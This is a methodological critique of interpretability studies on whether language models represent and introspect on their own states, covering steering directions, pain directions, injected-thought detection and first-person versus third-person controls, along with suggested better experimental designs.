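A pilot with five prompts per group had given a d of 8.87, more than twice the later value of 4.2. Dadfar attributes the drop to small-sample inflation and mentions that the larger set was also more diverse. The diversity may well matter more. With five prompts per group, d overstates the true value by about 11% on average, which would raise 4.2 to roughly 4.6. Chance can inflate d further, because five prompts give a poor estimate of the spread. But a few similar prompts also have little real spread, which raises d. If the gap between the means stayed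 the same, a spread 2.1 times as large would explain the entire drop.

Even 4.27 is a very large effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.08 to 6.51. More prompts of the same kind would narrow that interval but would not show which row of the table accounts for the effect.

### Steering and the random directions

Dadfar then added the direction to the model's activations at every step of generation (h′ = h + αd̂) and counted introspective words per 1,000 characters. In 200 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, half of them steered, steering raised the count from 13.8 to 16.6 under a neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 under one that denied the model had an inner life. The pooled d was 0.59. Dadfar dropped nine steered runs from the neutral comparison because they had fallen into repetitive loops, which would have inflated the count. The 8B model gave a similar result, with a d of 0.47. Mechanical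 vocabulary, such as "pattern-matching", hardly changed in either model.

The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but the evidence linking that effect to the glint activations is weak. Dadfar took the direction from the last layer and added it near the start of the network, at layer 2 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 5 of 80 in the 70B model, because a sweep found the largest effects there. A direction may not represent the same thing at such different depths. Dadfar also says that every later experiment used a single direction from the 8B model. This cannot be right for the 70B experiments, because activations have 8,192 numbers in the 70B model and 4,096 in the 8B model. The 70B runs must have used a second direction, for which Dadfar reports no glint similarities.

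Dadfar steered the 8B model with five random directions to check whether steering in any direction would have the same effect. Dadfar reports that all five gave "third-person analytical output", while the real direction produced first-person language about experience. However, the sample from a random direction begins "I process the prompt", which is also in the first person, though the sample doesn't mention hesitation, discomfort or itches. Dadfar gives no introspective word counts for the random directions, so they can't be compared with the d of 0.47.

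The glint direction raises the count more than a random direction does, which shows that it has some relevant content. That content could be self-examination or figurative language about sensations. A stricter control would be a direction taken from stories in which a human character notices glints of recognition. If that direction raised the count just as much, self-reference would not be needed to explain the steering result.

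Dadfar's other checks have similar limits. Steering produced at most two introspective words across a recipe, code and an explanation of photosynthesis, which rules out a direction that inserts such words everywhere. But a diary entry by a fictional character would have been a better test, because it offers many more openings than a recipe for words like "shimmer". The direction also had a cosine of only 0.063 with a known direction for refusing harmful requests, but most directions unrelated to refusal would also give a value near zero.

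An earlier abstract of *When Models Examine Themselves*, dated 9 February 2026, called the finding a "self-referential processing circuit". The later abstract calls it a direction, which fits the evidence better because Dadfar did not trace which parts of the network compute it.

### Do the model's words track its activations?

Dadfar's central claim is that words such as "loop" correspond to what is happening inside the model, but only while it examines itself. The evidence comes from an exercise that asks the model for 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when it processes "What are you?", and invites it to invent words for what it finds.

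In 50 unsteered runs of Llama 3.1 70B, Dadfar counted "loop" and related words such as "recursive" and "circular". For each run Dadfar also computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the activations at layer 5, which is the correlation between the activation's length at one token and at the token before:

A = corr(‖h(t)‖, ‖h(t−1)‖)

Runs with more loop words had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). Dadfar takes this to mean that successive activations are more alike in those runs. But the autocorrelation formula uses only the activations' lengths, and two activations of equal length can point in quite different directions.

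As a control, Dadfar had the model write 25 descriptive texts on subjects such as roller coasters, knitting and feedback systems. These contained 39 loop words each, compared with 4.4 in self-examination, and the correlation was 0.05. This same-token control, like the one with "glint", is useful because it shows that frequent use of "loop" does not guarantee the correlation.

Dadfar treats the combination of a significant result in self-examination and a null result in description as the evidence. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this inference among their ten mistakes, because one correlation can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ. The remedy is to test the difference directly. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, provide software for this, including Fisher's test for two independent groups:

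z = [atanh(r₁) − atanh(r₂)] / √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

For "loop", the numerator is 0.472 − 0.050 and the denominator is 0.258, so z is 1.63 and p is 0.10. The table shows the same test for Dadfar's other published pairs, including those from Qwen 2.5 32B. Maximum norm is the length of the longest activation in a run, and slow-wave power measures slow swings in activation length over the run.

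| Model | Words and metric | r, self-examination (50 runs) | r, description (25 runs) | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | "loop", autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Llama | "surge", maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | "mirror", slow-wave power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | "expand", slow-wave power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | "resonance", maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

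Dadfar classed "surge" as a general effect because it persists in descriptive text, and the table supports this. "Mirror" and "expand" show a real difference between the two tasks, but "loop", the main example, does not clearly show one. The 95% interval for its descriptive correlation runs from −0.35 to 0.44, so 25 texts were too few to exclude a value about as high as in self-examination. Dadfar calculates that the descriptive control could reliably detect correlations of 0.53 or more, but it needed to detect one of 0.44, which 25 texts would miss about four times in ten.

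Even a clear difference between the tasks could have a cause other than self-examination. One task produced numbered lists of up to 1,000 items, and the other produced descriptive texts such as an essay on roller coasters. Dadfar also tested ten control words in the self-examination runs, and one of them, "pull", had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, nearly as high as "loop". Dadfar replies that "pull" belongs to the method and tracks the output's dynamics by design. But those dynamics could also explain the correlation for "loop". A run that sticks to a repetitive format will contain more pulls, and the repetition could also produce steadier activations and more talk of loops.

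Text length might also explain the correlation, because Dadfar used total word counts and the exercise can produce between 3,000 and 30,000 tokens. Dadfar declined to adjust for length because deeper self-examination produces longer text, and noted that the descriptive "loop" texts were even longer yet showed no correlation. But length can produce a correlation across runs only if it varies between them, so it could not have produced one among the 25 descriptive texts if they were all about equally long, however high their average. Dadfar did adjust for length when checking "surge" in descriptive text, and could have done the same for "loop". The data and scripts for *When Models Examine Themselves* are public, so other researchers could still run that check.

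The study has most of what a control for format needs. In ten sessions, Dadfar asked a model for 1,500 numbered pulls about a forest at dawn, and the model produced words like "moss" and "dew" with no introspective vocabulary. Dadfar did not record activations in those sessions. A follow-up could record Llama's activations while it does the same task about roller coasters, which would keep the numbering and repetition but remove the self-examination.

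### How many pairs?

For Llama, Dadfar used five word families and six activation metrics, which makes 30 possible pairs in the unsteered runs alone. Qwen's three families and five usable metrics make another 15. Dadfar corrected for nine tests, which exclude two pairs that Dadfar reports as failures, "pulse" with slow-wave power in Llama and "resonance" with a faster band in Qwen.

Multiplying by 30 to correct for all the Llama pairs would raise the p-value for "loop" from 0.002 to about 0.06. The p-values for "mirror" and "expand" were below 0.0001 and would stay below 0.003 after the same correction. Correcting for the number of pairs tested therefore weakens the best-known result, but that number cannot explain all of the results.

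Dadfar answers that the nine tests were specified in advance. Dadfar took the word families from earlier work on other models, before collecting any activations, and matched them to metrics by meaning. Dadfar acknowledges that the tests were not preregistered. The account also fits some words better than others. Dadfar's list of words from the earlier models includes "loop" and "shimmer", but not "mirror" or "expand", which gave the strongest results.

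Words in the "shimmer" family were absent from the unsteered runs and appeared under steering, where increases in their number correlated with increases in the variability of activation length (r = 0.36 across 70 pairs of runs). The family includes "glimmer" and "flicker", which are close in meaning to "glint", so a direction built from "glint" may simply favour such words. Dadfar lists the "shimmer" correlation among those that vanish in descriptive text but does not report its value there.

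Dadfar does not claim that the models know what they are doing, even if the correlations hold up. A process could monitor the model's state and report on it accurately without any understanding. Dadfar also proposes a stronger test, checking whether autocorrelation rises within a run at the places where "loop" appears. Differences in length between runs could not produce that result, although a repetitive passage could.

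### The missing control: another system's glints

None of these checks compares the model's own processing with another model's. That comparison needs only a small change to the extraction prompt, which would begin "Examine Qwen's processing step by step" and keep the same request to report glints and the same definition. "Glint" would then keep its meaning and grammatical role, the topic would still be a language model's processing, and the comparison would no longer involve a lake.

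A researcher could score the new activations on Dadfar's direction. Suppose that glints average 10 in self-examination, 0 in the lake scenes and 8 when the model describes Qwen. The share of the original gap that depends on whose processing it is would be

(10 − 8) / (10 − 0) = 20%

The other 80% would come from sense, grammar and topic. If the Qwen prompt scored 1 instead, the share would be 90%, and Dadfar's interpretation would look much stronger.

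The model would probably write "I notice a glint" in one case and "Qwen registers a glint" in the other, which would reintroduce a pronoun confound. To avoid this, the researcher can write the answer instead of letting the model generate it, and use the same sentence after both prompts, such as "At this step there is a glint of recognition." The words just before and after "glint" are then identical, so any difference in its activation must come from the earlier instruction. Reading a middle layer as well as the last would reduce the influence of next-word prediction.

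The instructions still differ, since one contains "your own" and the other a name. The film scene with the ship's computer avoids this difference, because the engineer can give the computer Dadfar's original instruction, including "your own".

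## First-person and third-person versions of the same material

Asking a model about Qwen's glints instead of its own is an example of a common control, in which researchers write the same material once about "I" or "you" and once about somebody else. The swap changes the pronoun, and often much else, along with whose state the material describes, so a different result doesn't by itself show that it matters whose state it is. Two disputes from 2026 involve this problem. One is about whether a direction marks pain as belonging to a particular party or only marks the topic of pain. The other is about whether a model has access to its own activations that it doesn't have to another model's.

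### The claim that the pain direction is a topic signal

Tagliabue and colleagues built their pain direction from descriptions of painful situations, minus control sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral events. They wrote each set in both the first person ("I", "my") and the third person ("he", "she", "they"). Across 25 models, first-person pain sentences averaged +0.84 on the direction and third-person ones averaged −0.07, on a scale standardised on the first-person sentences. They considered this consistent with a representation of one's own pain but not enough to establish one.

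A Hugging Face user called maxvision disagreed, and released a copy of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B with the pain direction removed from its weights. According to Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, maxvision argues that the direction only tracks whether a text is about pain, regardless of who is in pain, because pain directions built from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly the same, and insults aimed at the model do not activate the direction.

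In the main experiment, Ferrara added the pain direction to models' activations and asked the models what had changed. They almost never named pain, although a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The models' failure to name pain would be unremarkable if the direction only marked a topic, so Ferrara checked each claim in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. The release uses a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, so these results can't show that maxvision measured it wrongly.

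### Swapped sentences

Ferrara built a second pain direction from the third-person sentences. Its cosine with the first-person direction was 0.73 in Llama, 0.67 in the smaller Qwen and 0.63 in the larger one. The first-person direction also separated third-person pain from third-person controls with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97. Ferrara concludes that the two directions share most, but not all, of their pain content.

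Tagliabue and colleagues wrote their sentences in two styles, a rigid template and freer language, and the directions from the two styles had an average cosine of 0.61. Changing the style therefore moved the direction about as much as changing the grammatical person did, which gave cosines of 0.63 to 0.73. Those values are too low to say that the first-person and third-person directions "nearly coincide", but they could be below 1 for reasons unrelated to who is in pain.

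Ferrara's next measurement is more informative. For each grammatical person, Ferrara subtracted the control sentences' average score on the first-person direction from the pain sentences' average.

| Model | First-person gap | Third-person gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.5 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 115.6 | 61.3 | 1.9 |

The units differ between models, so only the ratios are comparable. The design crosses pain with grammatical person, so any fixed amount that "I" adds to every sentence's score cancels within the first-person gap. A pure topic signal should therefore give equal first-person and third-person gaps, but the first-person gap was about twice as large. It was also larger at nearly every layer when Ferrara rebuilt the direction separately for each one.

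Tagliabue and colleagues did not apply this subtraction to the +0.84 and −0.07 they report, so the pronoun could account for some of that difference. As another check, they built the pain direction from four sets of word embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector regardless of context. Third-person pain scored higher than first-person pain in two sets, slightly lower in one, and clearly lower in the other (+0.29 for third-person, +0.68 for first-person). Swapping the words does not usually produce the drop by itself, so the language models are probably using the context.

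### How control sentences estimate the pronoun's share

Ferrara also measured how well a sentence's score distinguishes first person from third. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86 for pain sentences and 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences. The control sentences describe no pain, so any difference in score between their two versions must come from the pronoun and the small changes that go with it. Ferrara treats the lower range as the part of the separation due to the pronoun alone.

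Subtracting one AUROC from the other would not give the remaining share, because AUROC is not proportional to the distance between two averages. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, they convert to Cohen's d by

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The control sentences then differ by 0.29 to 0.47 standard deviations and the pain sentences by 1.19 to 1.53. On that reckoning the pronoun explains somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the difference for pain sentences. The rest depends on the combination of first person and pain.

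That combination need not involve ownership. Tagliabue and colleagues ended their sentences with "I feel:" and read the activation at the colon. After a sentence like "I burned my hand", the next word will probably name the pain. After a sentence about someone else's hand with the same ending, the next word is more likely to be a bystander's reaction, such as "sorry". Ferrara read the activations near the end of each network (layer 28 of 32 in Llama, for example), where they largely reflect the next word. First-person pain could score higher just because a pain word is likely to come next.

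The "I" in these sentences is an unnamed human narrator in a line of plain text, not the model. A difference in probe results between "I burned my hand" and "she burned her hand" shows at most that the model distinguishes a narrator's pain from a character's.

### Which sentences built the direction

There is a further problem with the ratio of two. Ferrara scored both versions on a direction built from the first-person sentences, which gives first-person pain an advantage from the start. Let g₁ be the average first-person pain activation minus the average first-person control activation, let g₃ be the same difference for the third person, and let c be the cosine between them. On the first-person direction, the two gaps are ‖g₁‖ and c‖g₃‖, so the ratio is

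R = ‖g₁‖ / (c‖g₃‖)

Even if g₁ and g₃ were equally long, R would be 1/0.73 = 1.4 in Llama and 1/0.63 = 1.6 in the larger Qwen.

On the third-person direction, the ratio would be c²R instead. From the published figures, this is about 1.1 for Llama, 0.9 for the smaller Qwen and 0.7 for the larger one, so third-person pain would score higher in both Qwen models. On a direction halfway between the two, which favours neither version, the ratio is cR, or about 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 for the three models in the same order. These are estimates, because Tagliabue and colleagues' method also removes the components along which the control sentences vary most, and the formulas rely on it removing the same components for both versions.

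First-person pain probably does produce a stronger response, but by roughly 20 to 50%, not 100%. The AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86 come from the same first-person direction and are probably too high for the same reason. Ferrara could check this without new data by also scoring both versions on the third-person direction.

### The same insults with three targets

To test the claim about insults, Ferrara wrote 20 insults and threats, such as "You are broken and defective and you should be thrown away." Each appeared in quotation marks after one of three introductions:

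- "Assistant, I am speaking to you directly."
- "Tomorrow I am going to say this to my coworker Daniel:"
- "This is what my partner said to me this morning:"

The quoted words are identical for all three targets, and every prompt ends with the closing quotation mark, so a reading at the last token can't pick up a different final word. Ferrara also put 20 ordinary requests, such as how long to boil an egg, after the same introductions. Each insult's score is its distance above those requests, measured in their standard deviations.

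At the late layer used for the sentence pairs, insults to the assistant scored 4.4 standard deviations above the requests in Llama, 9.7 in the smaller Qwen and 4.1 in the larger one. The same insults scored even higher when aimed at the coworker or the user.

Tagliabue told Ferrara that the original comparison between harm to the model and a user's suffering used middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer. The order of the targets changed with depth.

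| Model | Middle layer | Assistant | Coworker | Layers where the assistant clearly leads both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 6.16 | 5.98 | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 5.85 | 4.50 | 6 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 | 3.61 | 3.60 | 15 of 64 |

At these middle layers, insults to the assistant score higher than insults to the coworker in one model and tie with them in the other two. They score higher than insults to the user in all three. From the middle of each network onwards, insults to other people score higher in most layers. A study of a single layer could therefore have reported either result, depending on the layer. Ferrara reasonably concludes that neither the topic account nor the self-directed account alone explains the measurements.

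Twenty sentences are enough to show that the result doesn't depend on one or two odd insults. Ferrara calculates the confidence intervals over the sentences, so they apply to other insults after these same introductions. They don't cover other introductions, because each target has only one. The introductions place the coworker's insult tomorrow, the partner's this morning, and the assistant's now, and any of these differences in timing could produce the ordering.

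Subtracting the scores for ordinary requests removes whatever an introduction adds to the score of every sentence, but not what it adds only to a threat. For example, a plan to "break you, piece by piece" is serious when the user intends to say it to Daniel, but close to an empty threat when said to a chatbot. Dividing by the standard deviation of the requests can also distort the comparison. If a threat raises the raw score by 2.0 for both targets, but the requests have a standard deviation of 0.5 after one introduction and 0.4 after the other, the results are 4.0 and 5.0.

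Several introductions per target would help, especially matched pairs such as "I am now going to say this to you:" and "I am now going to say this to Daniel:". The researcher could then calculate the intervals over introductions as well as sentences.

Tagliabue and colleagues changed the target by rewriting 60 attacks on the model so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The average score on the pain axis fell by about 0.45, while scores on the fear direction fell by only about 0.2. Nearly all the other words stayed the same, so the topic can't explain much of the drop in the pain score, but the pronoun might. In the same 25 models, kind sentences addressed to "you" had scored 0.32 above neutral conversations. If being addressed accounts for all of that 0.32, it could also account for about 70% of the drop. Tagliabue and colleagues also mention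 the possibility that a user who insults themselves reads as suffering, which itself lowers the score.

A third account is that the direction tracks harm to whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles so that the assistant said every line, and read the activation where the user was about to reply. Harm to the party about to reply still scored 0.98 above the other speaker's suffering, compared with 1.07 before the swap. They say their tests are consistent with this account but do not establish it.

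### Injected thoughts

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a test of whether models can notice changes to their own activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeats it with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For each concept, the researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt about the concept:

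v = a(concept) − a(neutral)

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The model replied "Ok." They then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" They also asked what the thought was about. On injection trials, they added a multiple of the vector v at one layer, from just before the first question onwards.

At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's included a claim to have detected a thought. Without an injection, no answers did, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

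The injection might push the model towards saying "yes" to any question of this kind, so a "yes" isn't necessarily a result of introspection. To test this, the researchers showed the injected model a transcript of the same exchange with another AI model and asked whether that other model had received a thought. The injected model has no evidence about the other model, so a high rate of "yes" would reveal a bias. If the injected model detects its own injections through privileged access, which an outside observer lacks, it should say "yes" more often about itself than about the other model.

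At many layers, the rates for the other model were about as high as the first-person rates. At some early layers, the first-person rates were clearly higher. An earlier version of the study took that gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state.

### The length confound and the "Chat" prompt

The two prompts differed in length and format as well as grammatical person. The first-person prompt was a short live exchange over several turns, while the third-person prompt was one long message containing a transcript. The researchers therefore wrote three long prompts about the model itself, each introducing "a conversation between a researcher and yourself". One asked the model to answer from its "current internals". All three produced low detection rates at the early layers, similar to those for the other model.

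Most of the supposed evidence for direct access therefore came from the format. The researchers attribute the effect to length, but the long prompts also present the exchange as a past event and put it all in one message. Testing a live exchange padded to the same length would show whether length alone is responsible.

They then tried a short prompt about someone else. The user addresses "you, Qwen" and "you, Chat", and explains that the injections will go into Chat. Chat replies "Ok." under its own role label, and the user asks, "Do you, Qwen, detect an injected thought in Chat?" Together with the earlier prompts, this completes a crossed design, whose entries describe Qwen's detection rates at the early layers.

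| Whose injection the question concerns | Short exchange | Long transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | High | Low |
| Another model's | In between | Low |

Format matters in both rows. Person clearly matters only in the short exchanges, so the case for direct access depends on the difference between "high" and "in between". The researchers accept that this difference supports their earlier verdict, but they are less confident than before because the rates depend so much on the prompt and because "Chat" speaks under a role outside the usual template. A model might answer "no" more often just because the format is strange.

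### Plausibility

The question about Chat is also stranger. It is reasonable to ask whether Qwen notices thoughts injected into it, but Qwen has no obvious way to notice anything inside Chat. In the same study, with the injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its rate of detecting its own injected thoughts was higher than both. Agreement fell as the claims became more absurd, which may explain part of the gap between Qwen and Chat.

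False-alarm rates of zero cannot rule this out, because two questions can both get 0% while one is much closer to a "yes" than the other. Suppose that without an injection the log-odds of "yes" are −10 for the question about Qwen and −14 for the one about Chat, so the model almost never says "yes" to either. If an injection adds 11 to the log-odds of "yes" for any question of this kind, they rise to 1 and −3, or rates of 73% and 5%. The gap is 68 points even though the model in this example has no access to its own state.

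Comparing the shift in log-odds avoids this, since the shift is 11 for both questions. The researchers already recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the first-person condition, so they would only need to record them for Chat. A larger shift for the model's own injections would be much better evidence than a higher rate.

Ferrara's experiment on reporting pain includes a third-person control with a similar weakness. While the pain direction was active, the models either reported on their own state or judged the tone of a passage that the prompt attributed to another person. At the higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and 38.3% of its judgements of the neutral passage, so its reports about itself do not look like introspection. With the fear direction, Qwen2.5 7B did show a difference, naming fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements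 of the passage. But the model can read the passage, which gives it a reason to answer "neutral", while a question about its own feelings comes with no such text. Asking what another assistant feels, with no passage to read, would be a closer match.

### Checking a pair before using it

Changing the grammatical person gives a matched control only if the two versions are about equally long, familiar and plausible. Removing a pronoun direction from the activations would not fix a mismatch in any of these. Researchers can check all three on the unmodified model before running the experiment. Token counts measure length, and the average log probability per token roughly measures how familiar the wording is. For yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of "yes" measure the claim's plausibility under the model.

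The two versions of the pain sentences are similar in length, since the swap changes only a few short words. They may be less closely matched in familiarity, because a text can easily open with "I", while "she" in an opening sentence refers to somebody the reader hasn't met. The control sentences share that oddity, which is another reason to subtract them.

Questions about a model's hidden state are harder to match. A model has no way to answer a question about another model's activations, so an accurate model should say "no" or "I can't tell" however good its access to its own state is. The researcher can make both questions unanswerable by asking about an injection that will be made only after the model has replied. Any difference between "you" and "Chat" in those answers can't come from detecting that injection, and the researcher can subtract it from the difference in the real trials,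 again in log-odds. To keep the general push towards "yes" the same as in the real trials, the researcher would still need to inject an unrelated vector while the model answers, such as a random one of equal strength. The model might detect that vector, so the question would have to state explicitly that it is about the later injection.

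## The same description applied to someone else

Swapping "you" for "she" or a name changes a prompt's grammar and sometimes its plausibility. Another control keeps the description the same and changes only who it applies to.

### A label that describes nobody

In the Princeton study *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Metzgar tested whether LLaMA-2-13B-Chat represents its conversation partner as a human or an AI. The study isn't about self-representation, but researchers could use its control in studies that are.

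Two copies of the model talked for five turns. One copy's prompt identified its partner as "a human" (Gregory or Rebecca) or "an AI" (ChatGPT or GPT-4), but the partner was always the same model. In the control, the prompt used "a human" or "an AI" only as a code word for the session, so the label was present but described nobody. Each version produced 2,000 conversations, from 50 simulated participants on 40 topics.

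Metzgar then trained a linear probe at each of 41 layers to predict the label from the activation just before the participant responded, and held out a fifth of the conversations for testing.

| Measure | Partner label | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy | 79.5% (layer 39) | 55.0% (layer 35) |
| Mean accuracy | 73.6% | 51.7% |
| Layers above chance | 41 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Conversation measures that differed | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

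The last row covers features of the participant's language, such as questions, hedging and politeness. With a "human" partner, for example, the model asked more questions and talked more about mental states.

The control rules out the simplest lexical confound. If the words "a human" and "an AI" were enough for the probe to succeed, it should have succeeded with the code words too. Its best accuracy with them was 55.0%, or about 220 correct out of 400, which the best of 41 layers could easily reach by chance.

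### How well the code word matches

Unlike the control, the partner prompt also contains names. "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" are themselves AI vocabulary, so the probe could have learned to tell product names from first names. Metzgar could test this by making the whole phrase "ChatGPT (an AI)" the code word, or by dropping the names from the partner prompt. Crossing names with labels, as in "Gregory (an AI)", would show whether the probe responds to the name or the label.

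The prompts also differ in relevance, since a partner's identity matters throughout a conversation, unlike a code word that nobody asks for. The model might therefore retain the identity and drop the code word, regardless of what either describes. A closer control would tell the model that it will talk *about* Gregory, a human, which keeps the label relevant without applying it to the partner.

The largest problem is that the probe uses activations recorded after the conversations have already diverged. In the partner condition, 17 of the 23 language measures differed with the label, so the probe could have picked up a chatty style or a run of questions. The control had no such difference, so the gap between 79.5% and 55.0% combines any representation of the partner with the effects of earlier replies. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* also found label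 effects in GPT-3.5-turbo, although that model was more polite to "human" partners and LLaMA was more polite to "AI" ones.

The count of 41 layers is a hint of this problem. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, and elsewhere in the study Metzgar counts the token's starting vector as the extra one. That vector depends only on which token it is, so a probe can beat chance there only if the token tends to differ between the two groups, for instance because one group's messages end in question marks more often. The evidence is weak because Metzgar doesn't report the accuracy at that layer. The correction for multiple tests is lenient when nearly every layer passes, so an accuracy of about 54% may have been enough to pass.

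Metzgar also added the probes' directions to the model's activations while it answered 60 questions. Steering towards "human" rather than "AI" changed 13 of 21 language measures, and one "human" answer was full of stage directions like "*giggle*". The directions therefore affect style, but a direction that encoded only the style of the transcripts would too, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

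To keep every word after the prompt identical, a researcher could replay each conversation from the code-word runs after each of the two partner prompts and read the activation at the same token. Reading the activation before the participant's first reply would also work and needs no new text.

For self-representation, the equivalent pair would be "You are an AI" and "Your code word is 'an AI'". The same cautions apply, especially the last one, because a model that has described itself for several turns has filled the context with words about itself.

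### When the description changes too

In a later experiment, Metzgar asked what the partner directions encode. For each of several concepts, such as emotions or attention, Metzgar wrote 40 prompts about humans and 40 about AIs, and compared the difference in activations between the two sets with the probe's weights. All ten mental concepts aligned with the probe more closely than either control. One control contrasted round and angular shapes. The other contrasted human biology with its nearest AI equivalent, such as cells repairing a wound with subroutines repairing a corrupted module.

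The biological control is a good idea because it also mentions humans and AIs, so those words alone can't explain why the mental concepts aligned better. However, the paired prompts don't keep the description fixed. In one pair about emotions, the human takes a deep breath to calm down, while the AI runs a scheduled cooldown routine to reduce its processing intensity. The difference between the activations for the two prompts therefore includes the change from managing a feeling to running a maintenance procedure, as well as the change from human to AI.

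### One question about humans, AI and "you"

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, changed much less. They wrote 51 general questions about consciousness and asked each one about humans, about large language models and about "you". Replacing "humans" with "you" in "Is it true that humans have subjective experiences?" makes it a question about the model.

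Kaiser and Enderby also trained probes to detect whether a model represents the correct answer to a question as "yes", whatever it outputs. The training questions had known answers and covered the same three entities. Each entity had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because otherwise a probe could learn that questions about humans usually have the answer "yes". To separate the model's representation of the answer from its output, they included runs in which the system prompt told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No".

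The table gives the average probability of "Yes" in the models' own answers. The rows on other senses cover hearing, touch, smell and taste.

| Model | Questions | Humans | Language models | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Other senses | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
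| Llama 3.1 70B | Other senses | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Other senses | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

On the general questions, Qwen's answers about its own consciousness are close to its answers about language models in general. The difference is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the pairing of the questions is ignored, so it could well be chance. Had Kaiser and Enderby compared "you" only with humans, they would have found a difference of 0.82, which might have looked like a strong view Qwen had about itself.

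Models' predictions of their own behaviour follow a similar pattern. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* found that these predictions mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the predictions more favourable but no more specific to the model.

The questions about other senses seem to show the opposite. GPT-OSS never said that language models can hear or smell, but it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.71 when the questions were about "you". Kaiser and Enderby read the written reasoning of GPT-OSS and Qwen and found that the models sometimes took "you" to mean the user, even though the system prompt had told them that they were language models. For example, when asked about noticing changes in a smell, Qwen reasoned about whether a person could.

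The probes made the same mistake. On these questions, the best of them gave "you" an average score of 0.71 in GPT-OSS, 0.55 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen. The probe probably detected correctly that the answer was "yes" for whomever the model represented as "you". This is more likely than GPT-OSS believing it has senses that it lacks. Using the model's name instead of "you" would help if the model recognises the name.

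### Traits of the assistant, the user and a third party

Bogdan and Lindsey came closest to applying one description to the model and to somebody else. In their conversations, each user or assistant turn described one of eight characters in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The probe's task was to classify the trait of every character described so far, using the middle-layer activation at each full stop.

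An ordinary linear probe does badly at this because the model may represent a trait along one direction while describing a character and along another once the conversation has moved on. The multi-slot probe therefore contains several linear classifiers, called slots. For each character, a small routing layer reads the activation and decides how much weight to give each slot:

p = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α₅z₅)

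Here z₁ is the first slot's list of 15 trait scores and α₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the softmax turns the weighted sum of the scores into probabilities. In Qwen3-32B, one slot gave 29.2% accuracy on these conversations and five gave 56.8%, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

In the self-description test, the assistant described itself in the second turn and the user described themselves in the third. Both descriptions came from the same pool as before, rewritten in the first person. For example, the original described a character called Ryan who wakes at dawn without an alarm, and the assistant now wrote "Me: I wake at dawn". If the model stored its own traits in a special way, the probe should have needed a different slot for them, or predicted them less accurately.

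The same slots predicted self-described traits at the same positions, and about as accurately, for the assistant and the user. Bogdan and Lindsey also found no privileged processing in Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B, though they don't publish those results in detail. They take this as evidence against a special role for self-referential information in these models.

The null result is some evidence that there is no difference, because the probe could have detected one. When it had five slots, one largely duplicated another, so it could have used that slot for the self instead. Doing so could also have improved its fit in training, since 28 of the 144 training examples from each conversation came from the assistant's self-description.

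### How far the null result reaches

The probe's only task was to predict traits, so it could have missed a mark that says "this is me" and is the same for every trait. Li and colleagues describe the mark they look for as a fixed vector u, added to the activation when a message is the model's own. If a slot has weights W, adding u changes its trait scores by

Wᵀ(h + u) − Wᵀh = Wᵀu

Since u carries no information about which trait is present, training can make Wᵀu close to zero, and then the trait scores are the same with or without the mark. The null result is therefore evidence that the model doesn't use a separate code for its own traits, but it is little evidence about whether the model marks the description as its own. Li and colleagues' mark also concerns who wrote a message, which they test by putting identical text under different role labels. "Me" and "Ryan", however, both appear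 in messages from the assistant.

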